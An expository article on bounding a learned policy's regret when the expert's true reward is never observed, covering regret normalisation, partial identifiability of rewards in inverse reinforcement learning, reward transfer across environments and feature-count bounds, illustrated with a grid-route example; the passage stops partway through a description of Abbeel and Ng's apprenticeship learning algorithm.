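# Assessing regret when the true reward is never observed

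## Judging a policy by a reward it never sees

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning in which an agent learns a task by watching an expert, either a person or a program, perform it. The expert has a standard for doing the task well but never writes it down as a score. People later judge the agent's own behaviour by that standard, even though the agent never saw it. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that learned to lift patients from their beds by watching an expert. Before anyone relies on the robot, its makers would want an upper limit on how much worse its behaviour might be than the best possible behaviour. If the limit were too high, the robot could ask for more demonstrations.

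Researchers call this shortfall regret. It would be simple to calculate if we had the expert's standard as a number for every situation, but it is hard to say anything reliable about it when the only evidence is what the expert did.

### Policies, returns and features

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. It also has a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

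A policy, written π, is a rule for acting: for each state it gives the probability of each action. An agent that follows a policy passes through a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and collects a reward in each. The policy's expected return is the average of the discounted sum of those rewards, taken over the starting states and over all the chance in the environment and in the policy:

V^π(R) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

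V*(R) is the highest expected return any policy can achieve under R, and a policy that achieves it is optimal for R. A demonstration is a recorded state paired with the action the expert took there, or a whole trajectory of such pairs.

Much of the work on this subject also assumes that the reward is linear in features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as the kind of ground underfoot or whether the car has left the road. If φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists a weight for each, then R(s) = w · φ(s), a weighted sum. The expected return then splits into two parts:

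V^π(R) = w · μ(π)

Here μ(π) denotes the policy's feature counts, the expected discounted sum of each feature under the policy. The feature counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, and the weights w encode everything the expert cares about. Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that making the reward linear in the features does not limit what it can express, because the features can be non-linear functions of the state. This holds while the designer can still choose the features, but once they are fixed, no weights can represent a preference that none of the features captures.

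Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to recover an expert's reward function, written R*, from a set of demonstrations and a Markov decision process with the reward function removed. The problem has no unique answer, since infinitely many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

### A choice of routes

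A simplified example from *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) illustrates the definitions. An expert teaches a robot to reach a goal on a grid where white cells carry a small penalty and red cells carry a large one.

Suppose that crossing a white cell gives a reward of −1 and crossing a red cell gives a reward of −r. The expert knows r, but the agent does not. A route's features are the numbers of white and red cells it crosses, and the weights are −1 and −r. Every route ends at the goal, and rewards are not discounted.

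Two routes lead from starting point A to the goal. One crosses 1 white cell and 1 red cell, and the other crosses 4 white cells. In the only demonstration, the expert takes the route with 4 white cells. The agent must then reach the goal from a different starting point, B, where it has three options: a shortcut over 1 white cell and 1 red cell, a detour over 9 white cells, and a longer detour over 20 white cells.

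The shortcut has a penalty of 1 + r and the detour has a penalty of 9, so the shortcut is best when r is below 8 and the detour when r is above 8. The long way is never best. The expert's choice at A fits r = 5 and r = 20 equally well. The rejected route's penalty would have been 6 instead of 4 at r = 5, and 21 at r = 20.

### Regret, and why ordinary evaluation cannot compute it

The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is

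regret(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R)

Many papers call the same quantity expected value difference or policy loss. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is optimal for R. Both terms use the same reward function. For the routes from B, two possible values of r give these figures:

| Route from B | White cells | Red cells | Return if r = 5 | Regret if r = 5 | Return if r = 20 | Regret if r = 20 |
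|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 | 1 | −6 | 0 | −21 | 12 |
| Detour | 9 | 0 | −9 | 3 | −9 | 0 |
| Long way | 20 | 0 | −20 | 14 | −20 | 11 |

If r = 5, an agent that takes the detour has regret 3. If r = 20, an agent that takes the shortcut has regret 12. An agent that does not know r cannot tell which column applies.

The obvious way to evaluate a policy is to run it many times and average the rewards. When that is too dangerous or too slow, engineers use off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's return from data collected by another. Both methods need observed rewards. Brown points out that in the demonstration setting, nobody observes the rewards or knows the policy that produced the data.

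More experience does not reveal the missing weights. An agent could walk the detour a thousand times and learn its feature counts perfectly, 9 white and 0 red, without learning anything about r. The missing weights also enter the formula twice, because they determine both the return of the assessed policy and which policy is best. The agent knows that the detour's return is −9 whatever r is, but the detour's regret is 3 in one case and 0 in the other.

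Researchers who develop these methods can write a reward function themselves, hide it from the agent, and look at it afterwards. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) review the common ways of judging a learnt reward function: measuring its numerical distance from the true one, checking it on a test set, or optimising a policy for it and scoring that policy under the true reward. All of these require access to the true reward or to values of it. *STARC* also finds numerical distance unreliable even with that access, because two reward functions can be far apart and rank all policies identically, or be very close and rank them in opposite order.

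### The expert's policy and the best policy

Two different comparisons go by the name of regret in this literature. One sets the assessed policy against the expert's own policy. The other sets it against the best policy under the expert's reward. They agree only if the expert acts optimally. Writing V^E(R) for the expert's expected return, the relation is

V*(R) − V^π(R) = [V*(R) − V^E(R)] + [V^E(R) − V^π(R)]

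The left side is regret as defined above. The right side splits it into the expert's own regret and the agent's gap to the expert. This gap can be negative, since the agent may do better than the expert.

Suppose r is actually 2. From A, the route with the red cell would total 3, while the expert's route of 4 white cells totals 4, so the expert made a small mistake, with regret 1. An agent that copies the expert at A has no gap to the expert but still has regret 1. An agent that takes the red cell beats the expert by 1 and has regret 0.

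Much of the early theory concerns the gap between the agent's performance and the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proposed in 2004 that an agent should look for a policy whose feature counts match the expert's. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still includes the result that if the feature counts differ by at most ε and the reward weights have length at most 1, then the expected returns differ by at most ε. This holds even if the agent misidentifies the reward function. But it only guarantees performance close to the expert's, however good or bad that is.

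Current work on imitation learning often uses this comparison. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) looks for policies with small regret "with respect to the expert policy" when the learner sees only a corrupted version of what the expert would do. That paper and the robotics textbook both write the expert's policy as π*, whereas Brown and Niekum use π* for the optimal policy under the expert's reward. A reader who moves between these works can easily confuse a bound on regret relative to the expert with a bound on regret relative to the optimal policy.

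*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies a learner that answers a series of questions but never observes the reward for each answer. Because the demonstrated answers may be arbitrary, the analysis separately tracks three totals under the same hidden reward: what the learner collects, what the demonstrator collects, and what the best answer in every round would have collected. The regret bound grows with the square root of the gap between the demonstrator's total and the best possible total.

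Brown and Niekum chose the comparison with the best policy for two reasons. It suits noisy or partial demonstrations, because the standard is the optimal policy for a reward, not the states a fallible expert happened to visit. It also covers starting points from which nobody gave a demonstration. If the agent starts at A half the time and at B half the time, a policy that is perfect at A but takes the detour at B has an average regret of 1.5 when r = 5, even though there is no expert behaviour at B to compare with. The drawback is that nobody has seen the best policy under R*, so a method has to infer more before it can bound the distance to it.

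### The problem stated formally

Brown and Niekum seek a high-confidence upper bound on a policy's regret under R*, measured against the best policy. The inputs are a Markov decision process without its reward function, the policy to assess, and a set of demonstrations D. The policy can come from any source. An engineer may have tuned it by hand, or an agent may have learned it on a different task with a known reward, but most often it is learned from D.

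Trinh and colleagues turn the bound into a criterion for when the demonstrations suffice. A user picks a tolerable regret ε and a confidence level α, and the demonstrations are sufficient when

P( regret(π, R*) ≤ ε | D ) ≥ α

The expert's reward R* is fixed, so the probability here describes the agent's uncertainty about R* given the demonstrations, rather than any randomness in R* itself.

In the route example, the detour has regret 8 − r if r is below 8, and no regret otherwise. An agent that plans to take the detour and tolerates a regret of 2 therefore needs to be confident that r is at least 6. To take the shortcut with the same tolerance, it needs to be confident that r is at most 10. The general method is similar but uses many weights instead of one. It summarises the result as a value at risk, which is the level that regret stays at or below with a chosen probability.

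Which value of ε is reasonable is harder to say, because it depends on what a unit of regret is worth.

### Regret has no natural unit

Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change how policies rank. If we multiply by 10, so that a white cell has a reward of −10 and a red cell −50, the shortcut is still the best route from B and the detour is still second, but the detour's regret rises from 3 to 30. The expert would behave the same way under both reward functions, so no demonstration could distinguish them.

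*Stable Policy Learning* (2026), which scores policies by welfare, gives the general rule that when the welfare W of every policy becomes b + aW, expected regret is multiplied by a. The constant b drops out because it raises the welfare of the best policy and the assessed policy equally. Adding b to each step's reward also leaves regret unchanged in a task that never ends, because it adds b/(1 − γ) to every return. But in the route example, where routes differ in length, adding 1 per cell would cancel the penalty for white cells and make the long way as good as the detour.

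Brown and Niekum consider the problem ill-posed as it stands, because multiplying the reward by a positive constant can turn any positive regret into any other positive number. Trinh and colleagues call a threshold in raw reward units "uninterpretable". A user asked to set the threshold ε would have no basis for choosing a value.

The figures 3 and 12 in the example are meaningful only because the example fixes the penalty for a white cell at 1. Regret is then measured in white cells, so a regret of 3 is a loss equal to walking through three extra white cells. Fixing one weight this way is a good remedy if the designer knows of something, such as time or money, that the expert certainly dislikes spending and whose value people understand. If the expert did not mind white cells at all, they would carry no penalty, and regret could not be measured in them.

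### Fixing the norm of the weights

The most common remedy treats all features alike and fixes the size of the weight vector. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1, while Trinh and colleagues require this of the squares. Such a rule excludes only the all-zero reward function, since any other can be rescaled to satisfy it. Rescaling alone can then no longer make regret grow without limit.

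In the example, the detour's regret at r = 5 is 3, and the shortcut's regret at r = 20 is 12, four times as large. Both rules make the two almost equal. The rule of absolute values divides regret by 1 + r, which gives 3/6 = 0.50 for the detour and 12/21 = 0.57 for the shortcut. The rule of squares divides by √(1 + r²), which gives 0.59 and 0.60.

This can change what a cautious agent ought to do. Suppose the agent gives r = 5 a probability of 0.7 and r = 20 a probability of 0.3, and picks the route with the lower expected regret. Measured in white cells, expected regret is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for the detour and 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 for the shortcut, so the agent takes the detour. With the absolute values fixed at 1, it is 0.35 for the detour and 0.17 for the shortcut, so the agent takes the shortcut. The best route for each value of r stays the same, but fixing the absolute values changes how heavily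 a loss under one candidate reward weighs against a loss under another. This affects any probability statement about regret, because such a statement has to pool losses across candidate rewards.

Skalse and colleagues object to fixed norms for a related reason. They show that the size of a reward function can be arbitrarily large while the difference between the best and worst policies is arbitrarily small. For example, if every route from a starting point crosses exactly one red cell, and the number of white cells ranges from 2 to 10, then r doesn't affect the choice of route. Yet if r = 99, fixing the norm divides all regrets by 100. Taking the worst route instead of the best then gives a regret of 0.08, so a threshold of 0.1 would accept the worst possible policy.

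The regret also depends on the units in which the designer measures the features. If the designer records red ground in tens of cells, one red cell counts as 0.1, and the weight on red ground has to be −10r to express the same preference. At r = 5 the absolute weights then add up to 51, and the detour's regret drops from 0.50 to 0.06, although the task and the expert are unchanged. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012), Neu and Szepesvári show the corresponding weakness in guarantees based on feature counts. They construct a case with two features in which a policy's counts stay within ε of the expert's, but the ratio of the policy's performance to the expert's falls towards minus infinity as the difference in scale between the features grows.

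### Dividing by the regret of a random policy

A different approach leaves the weights alone and divides regret by something that carries the same unit. Trinh and colleagues divide by the regret of a policy that picks its actions uniformly at random:

normalised regret = (V*(R) − V^π(R)) / (V*(R) − V^rand(R))

A value of 0 means that the policy is optimal, and 1 means that it is no better than acting at random. Scaling constants and any constant added to all returns cancel, so a user can set ε as a percentage.

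From B, a random agent that picks each of the three routes with equal probability has an average cost of 11.67 if r = 5, which is 5.67 more than the best route. The detour's normalised regret is therefore 3/5.67 = 0.53. If r = 20, the random agent's average cost is 16.67 and its regret is 7.67, so the shortcut's normalised regret is 12/7.67 = 1.57. Because this is above 1, taking the shortcut when r = 20 is worse than picking a route at random, on average, which was not clear from the raw regret of 12.

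A similar measure divides regret by the full range of returns, V*(R) minus the return of the worst policy. Turner proposed it as proportional regret in the dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and Skalse and colleagues use the same range in their definition of a sound distance between reward functions. They argue that a loss should be judged relative to the range of achievable returns. The measure always lies between 0 and 1. If a policy scores 0.1 under some reward function, it scores 0.9 under the negative of that function, so an agent with no evidence about which of the two is right cannot guarantee a score below one half.

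The table collects the figures for the two mistakes under each scale.

| Scale | Detour, r = 5 | Shortcut, r = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| White cell costs 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Absolute weights add up to 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Squared weights add up to 1 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Divided by the regret of a random policy | 0.53 | 1.57 |
| Divided by the range from best to worst | 0.21 | 1.00 |

Both ratios are undefined when all policies are equally good, because the denominator is zero. Turner sets the measure to 0 in that case, which makes sense because no policy can incur any regret. A more serious weakness is that random behaviour is often an easy standard to beat. Trinh and colleagues test thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 and regard anything above half the regret of a random policy as unreasonable. The detour, at 0.53, just fails the loosest threshold. If we add a fourth route from B, a pointless loop of 200 white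 cells, the random agent takes it a quarter of the time and its regret rises to 52.75. The detour's normalised regret then drops to 0.06, which passes even the strictest threshold, although the detour is exactly as bad as before. Dividing by the range has the same problem and gives 0.02.

Real tasks have many such loops. An agent that picks a random direction at every cell of a grid wanders back and forth, and one that steers a car at random leaves the road. In tasks where nearly any sensible policy scores close to zero, a threshold of 0.1 may be far too lax, so a user would have to consider how the random policy actually performs when choosing the threshold.

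### Improvement over a baseline

Sometimes there is a better standard to hand than random behaviour. A robot may arrive with a default policy, or its owner may already have trained it to do a related task safely. For these cases Trinh and colleagues propose percent improvement over a baseline policy:

improvement = (V^π(R) − V^base(R)) / V^base(R)

A higher percent improvement is better, so the agent needs a lower bound on it, rather than the upper bound it needs for regret. The paper recommends normalised regret when no baseline exists or when the user cares about the remaining loss itself, and percent improvement when the aim is to do better than an existing policy.

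Multiplying all returns by a positive constant leaves percent improvement unchanged, but adding a constant to them does not. With the long way as the baseline and the detour as the assessed policy, the formula gives (−9 + 20)/(−20), or −55%, even though the detour saves 11 cells. Dividing by the absolute value of the baseline's return would fix the sign, but the result would still depend on the added constant. If reaching the goal earns a bonus of 30, the returns are 10 and 21 and the improvement is 110%. With a bonus of 100 it is 14%, and with a bonus of 20 the baseline's return is zero and the measure is undefined. Every agent reaches the goal by every route, so the bonus doesn't affect which route is better. Turner raises the same objection to relative regret, an older measure that divides regret by V*(R). Percent improvement is safe to use only where returns are positive and zero has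 a real meaning, such as no goods delivered.

One could instead divide the gain over the baseline by the largest gain available, V*(R) − V^base(R). This equals 1 minus normalised regret, with the baseline in place of the random policy. At r = 5 the detour recovers 11 of the 14 cells that the long way wastes, or 79%, and neither a bonus at the goal nor a useless fourth route can change that figure. However, the ratio is unstable when the baseline is already nearly optimal, and it again depends on the best policy.

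A comparison with a baseline avoids that dependence, and here it has an advantage over every form of regret. Neither the detour nor the long way touches a red cell, so the detour is better by 11 whatever r is. The agent can be certain of this at B without having learned anything about red cells from the expert, but it cannot tell whether a shortcut it passed up would have saved another 3.

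## Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

The agent at B lacks one number, r, and even unlimited demonstrations may not supply it. Suppose the agent knows the expert's policy exactly, as if it had watched the expert forever, and also knows the behavioural model, which is the rule that links the expert's reward to the expert's actions. Many reward functions usually still fit. Researchers call such a reward partially identifiable, meaning that the evidence narrows it down to a set of candidates and more evidence of the same kind cannot narrow it further. Whether this matters for regret depends on how the remaining candidates differ.

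### The set of rewards that fit

The simplest behavioural model is that the expert acts optimally. Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, gave an exact condition for a reward to fit such an expert. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities between states when the agent takes action a, and P_π the same matrix when it follows the policy π. Then π is optimal under R if and only if, for every action a,

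(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, so it lists the expected return of π from each state. At every state, the condition compares taking π's action once with taking action a once, and the agent follows π from then on in both cases. If no single departure of this kind improves the return, no other policy does either.

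Each of these inequalities is linear in R. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) therefore describes the rewards that satisfy them as a region with flat sides, which can shrink each time the learner sees the expert's policy in another environment. The all-zero reward is always in the region because it makes the left side of each inequality zero. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so no demonstration can rule it out.

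The expert makes only one choice at A, so the condition reduces to comparing two routes. If a white cell has weight w₁ and a red cell has weight w₂, the expert's route of 4 white cells is optimal when 4w₁ ≥ w₁ + w₂, or 3w₁ ≥ w₂. Half of all possible pairs of weights satisfy this, including (0, 0), (−1, −10) and (1, 0). The last pair describes an expert who enjoys white cells and would take the long way from B. If the white cell's weight is fixed at −1, every r of at least 3 still satisfies the condition.

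### Potential shaping

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. It applies to rewards that can depend on the whole step, from a state s through an action a to the next state s′. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives the (discounted) potential of each state it enters and pays back the potential of each state it leaves. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added rewards sum to

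[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes as n grows, because Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. The return of the trajectory therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Averaging over trajectories gives

V^π(R′) = V^π(R) − E[Φ(s₀)]

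for every policy π. The best policy's return falls by the same amount, so the shift cancels in the regret:

regret(π, R′) = V*(R′) − V^π(R′) = V*(R) − V^π(R) = regret(π, R)

In the route example, suppose the first cell of the detour has potential 7 and every other cell has potential 0. The agent gains 7 on entering that cell and loses 7 on leaving it, so the detour's total penalty is still 9. Adding a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Since Φ can be any function, shaping alone produces infinitely many rewards that fit the same behaviour. To bound its regret, an agent can ignore the differences between these rewards, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

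### Ambiguity that another environment could remove

Many rewards can fit the same demonstrations, and Amin and Singh classify this ambiguity by whether further experiments could help resolve it. Ambiguity is representational if no experiment could remove it. Two rewards that depend only on the state lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The all-zero reward is also a case of representational ambiguity, because no experiment can rule it out. Ambiguity is experimental if two rewards both explain what the expert did in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

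In one example, an expert in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. This could mean that only x is rewarding, or that a square y on some of these paths is also rewarding, but less so. Moving the walls and observing the expert again distinguishes the two explanations. In one arrangement, the expert goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that y is rewarding and roughly how its reward compares with that of x.

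If experimenters could set the transition probabilities at will, they could find the rewards of d states to within ε using a number of environments that grows only as log(d/ε). Rewards are scaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has 1. The experimenters identify these two states by having the expert choose between pairs of states. In each remaining state, the expert either stays there for good or accepts a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability p and otherwise to the best. The state's reward is 1 − p at the value of p that makes the expert indifferent. The experimenters can search for this value in all states at once by repeatedly halving the range.

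Amin and Singh consider such control unrealistic, so they also simulated experimenters who could only place walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of 1,300 attempts to infer these rewards from a single maze was off by more than 5 on some square, on average.

The ambiguity about r is also experimental, meaning that watching the expert make other choices could reduce it. Suppose the expert had to choose between a route with 1 white and 1 red cell and a route with n white cells. If the expert took the all-white route, r would have to be at least n − 1. An agent that knew r was between 3 and 35 could narrow it to a range of width 1 by watching five such choices, with n chosen each time to halve the remaining range.

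### When ambiguity affects regret

The demonstration at A fits all three values of r in this table, which gives the consequences at B.

| r | Best route from B | Regret of the detour | Regret of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Shortcut | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | Detour | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | Detour | 0 | 12 |

If 10 and 20 were the only candidates, the agent could take the detour without regret and would not need to know which was right, because every reward that fits the demonstrations would favour the detour. Once 4 is among the candidates, no route is best under all of them, and the agent risks some regret whichever it takes.

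This also depends on which policy someone wants to assess. Suppose an engineer has programmed the robot to take the shortcut and wants to know the regret of that policy. If the candidates are 10 and 20, the regret is either 2 or 12. When the same policy is best under every candidate, its regret is zero, but the regret of other policies can still differ widely from one candidate to another.

### What different experts reveal

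Skalse and Abate work out what remains undetermined about the reward under three behavioural models, given unlimited data from one environment. An optimal expert reveals the least, because the expert's behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. Making the other actions worse by any amount would not change what the expert does. All rewards that fit the behaviour then have the same best policies, but they can rank the other policies differently except in the smallest environments.

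Even agreement on the best policies requires an expert who takes each optimal action some of the time. At r = 3 the two routes from A are equally good, so r = 3 fits the single demonstration there. An agent that settled on r = 3 might then cross the red cell, and its regret would be 17 if r is really 20.

A Boltzmann-rational expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A maximum-causal-entropy expert maximises the expected return plus a bonus for randomness, equal to 1/β times the entropy of the action probabilities at each step. Both experts sometimes take worse actions, and how often they take them shows how much worse those actions are.

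If we treat the choice of route at A as a single action, the two models are the same. The log odds of the white route over the red route are β(r − 3). With β = 0.1, the expert takes the white route with probability 0.52 if r = 4, 0.67 if r = 10 and 0.85 if r = 20. An agent that knows β and the exact probability can solve for r. If it does not know β, it cannot tell r = 10 with β = 0.1 from r = 4 with β = 0.7.

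For both of these models, with β known, Skalse and Abate prove that the fitting rewards differ only by potential shaping and by moving reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Neither difference affects regret, so any given policy has the same regret under every fitting reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves a related result for maximum-causal-entropy experts: nobody needs to recover the reward in order to compare policies in the original environment. The logarithm of the expert's action probabilities can stand in for it, because

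(1/β) log π(a|s) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

where V(s) is the expert's expected return from state s, including the entropy bonus. In expectation, the right side is R after potential shaping with V as the potential, so it gives every policy its true regret. A slightly erratic expert is thus a better teacher than a perfect one for this purpose, provided the agent knows exactly how the errors arise.

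### How a change of dynamics makes harmless ambiguity harmful

This holds only while the agent stays in the environment of the demonstrations. Suppose a new wall near B lengthens the detour from 9 white cells to 15. The detour is now best only if r is above 14. With r = 10, the shortcut is best because it costs 11 and the detour costs 15. With r = 20, the shortcut costs 21, so the detour is best. Before the wall went up, the best route was the same for both values of r.

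Skalse and Abate show that this can happen even when the expert's behaviour settles every policy's regret in the original environment. They describe a slippery grid where an agent that tries to move right lands on the cell to the right or on either of the cells diagonally above and below it, each with probability 1/3. The other directions work the same way. One pair of rewards that illustrates their point is the following:

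| Landing cell, relative to the old one | Reward R₁ | Reward R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 3 | −3 |
| Diagonally right | 0 | 3 |
| Straight left | −3 | 3 |
| Diagonally left | 0 | −3 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, under both R₁ and R₂, moving right earns 1 on average, moving left earns −1, and moving up or down earns 0, so no expert there could behave differently under the two rewards. On dry ground, where the agent always lands where it intends to, moving right is better under R₁ and moving left is better under R₂.

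Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. Suppose an agent can reach its destination directly or through a stopover. We add 90 to the reward for reaching the stopover and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. With γ = 0.9 this is potential shaping, and the two changes cancel. With γ = 0.8 the route through the stopover gains 90 − 80 = 10, and scaling up both changes can make this gain as large as we like.

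Skalse and Abate prove that, under all three behavioural models, if the transition probabilities change in even one state, the rewards that fit the demonstrations can be as far apart in the new environment as their measure of distance allows. This is a worst case over all rewards that can depend on the whole step. A designer who has good reason to believe that only the colour of the ground matters can rule out pairs such as R₁ and R₂. But the wall near B causes a problem even with just two features, so restricting the rewards helps only if the demonstrations also determine the weights that matter in the new environment.

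### Choosing environments so that the reward transfers

One remedy is to watch the expert in several environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) made generalisation to new tasks an explicit aim, whereas most earlier methods tried to mimic the expert in the environments at hand. In any one environment, some changes to the reward leave the expert's behaviour the same, so demonstrations there cannot reveal them. Only changes that go undetected in every environment remain ambiguous. With two environments, one can check whether they share any undetectable changes other than adding a constant. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds this yes-or-no test insufficient, because the error after transfer depends on an angle between the two environments' sets of undetectable changes. If the angle is small, the environments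 are nearly redundant, and a small error in the estimated policies can become a large error in the reward.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the environments in which to observe an expert. Their learner has a finite set of environments that share a reward but differ in their dynamics. In each of n rounds, it picks one and observes m trajectories there. They assume a maximum-causal-entropy expert with a known β and a reward that is linear in known features. The learner tracks how much information it has about each direction in which the reward weights could vary, and picks the environment that would add the most information in the directions where it has the least. This calculation needs a rough estimate of the reward, so the learner first cycles through all the environments.

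Villin and colleagues prove that, after a long enough warm-up, the worst regret across the set falls roughly as 1/(nm), where regret includes the entropy bonus. The rate depends on how many directions the environments can reveal between them, not on the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for directions that matter there but that no environment in the set reveals. Further demonstrations never reduce this term. For instance, if none of the training environments had any red cells, the agent would still not know which route to take from B, however many demonstrations it watched.

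In one test, the learner watched 100 trajectories in a set of 10 random environments, some much more alike than others, and then faced 1,000 new ones. The worst regret was 0.244 with a single fixed environment, 0.196 with cycling throughout, 0.136 with the two-phase method, and 0.126 without the warm-up. In a set of 100 random mazes, the learner without a warm-up needed only 20 trajectories to match what cycling achieved with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal, so the expert wandered at random, which revealed that all the reachable squares were worth the same.

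The guarantee therefore does not cover the most successful version. The necessary length of the warm-up depends on the true reward, so no one can calculate it, and Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget. They also used simulated experts that followed the assumed model exactly, in environments with at most 49 states.

### What the data have to cover

A learner that has to estimate the expert's policy from data also needs enough examples of the right actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions, then uses regression to turn the predicted probabilities into a reward. To select one of the rewards that fit, the user specifies the average reward in each state under a reference policy μ. A common choice is that doing nothing earns 0. The user's choice doesn't affect comparisons between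 policies in the original environment, but it does under new dynamics or a new discount factor, and the expert's actions alone cannot show whether it is correct.

The method's error bound requires three kinds of coverage:

- The expert must sometimes take every action that μ takes.
- The data must include the states that μ would visit in the long run.
- Those states must include the ones that the expert's actions lead to.

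The bound grows with the square root of the largest ratio between μ's probability for an action and the expert's. If μ always does nothing and the expert does nothing 1% of the time, the ratio is 100 and the bound multiplies the estimation errors by at least 10. If the expert's probability of doing nothing is zero, there is no bound. The bound also worsens as the expert becomes more predictable, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is hard to estimate. For example, an expert at A who almost never crosses the red cell provides hardly any data about how bad crossing it would be.

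Simulations in the same paper show the effect of thin coverage. As the number of available actions rose from 5 to 40, appearances of the reference action in the data fell from about 6,400 to 800. An older method, DeepPQR, relies on those appearances in its second stage, and its mean squared error rose above 4. The error of the new method, which learns from all actions, stayed below 0.5.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to regret in a new environment. If an agent first estimates the reward and then plans with it, errors in the estimate directly affect the plan. Solving both problems together largely cancels this effect, but the demonstrations must then cover the states and actions that the best policy would visit in the new environment. The resulting bound is on regret under the reward that the user's reference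 policy selects, so it applies to the expert's own reward only if the user's assumption about that policy is true.

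## Guarantees that hold for every reward in a class

The oldest way to guarantee an agent's performance does not require knowing the true reward or choosing between the candidate rewards that fit the demonstrations. If the agent behaves so much like the expert that their returns are close under every reward in some class, then their returns are also close under the true reward, as long as the true reward belongs to that class.

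### The largest gap in feature counts

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gap to the expert depends only on the weights and on two sets of feature counts. Writing μ_E for the expert's feature counts,

V^E(R) − V^π(R) = w · μ_E − w · μ(π) = w · (μ_E − μ(π))

The right side has one term per feature: its weight times the difference between the expert's count and the agent's. The sum cannot shrink if we make every term positive and then replace every difference with the largest one. This gives

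w · (μ_E − μ(π)) ≤ ‖w‖₁ × (largest gap in any feature count)

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With that sum fixed at 1, the largest gap is itself a bound, which Brown and Niekum call the worst-case feature count bound. No smaller number would hold for the whole class, because one of the allowed rewards puts all its weight on the feature with the largest gap.

From A, the expert crosses 4 white cells and no red ones, while the other route has 1 of each. The counts differ by 3 for white and 1 for red, so the bound for an agent that takes the red cell is 3. A reward of +1 for each white cell and 0 for each red one produces this difference, which would mean that the expert enjoys walking on white. If both colours carry a penalty, as in the example, the difference in reward is (r − 3)/(1 + r) when the absolute weights add up to 1. This is 0.33 at r = 5 and 0.81 at r = 20, and it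 never reaches 1. A designer who knew that neither colour was desirable could therefore lower the bound from 3 to 1.

The bound can also rank policies incorrectly. Brown and Niekum computed it for three policies in a driving simulator, using a single demonstration that avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. A policy that never hit another car but preferred the right lane had a bound of 5.51, the worst of the three. A policy that ignored other cars had a bound of 1.93, and one that tried to hit them had a bound of 4.11. Cars are always in some lane but collide only occasionally, so the largest gaps were in the lane features.

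### Matching the expert's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a learning algorithm on a similar inequality, which uses the straight-line distance between the two sets of feature counts instead of the largest gap. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats two steps:

1. Find the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin.
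2. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.

The algorithm stops when no reward weights make the expert outperform every policy on the list by more than ε. The agent then mixes these policies by picking one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the mixture's feature counts within ε of the expert's.

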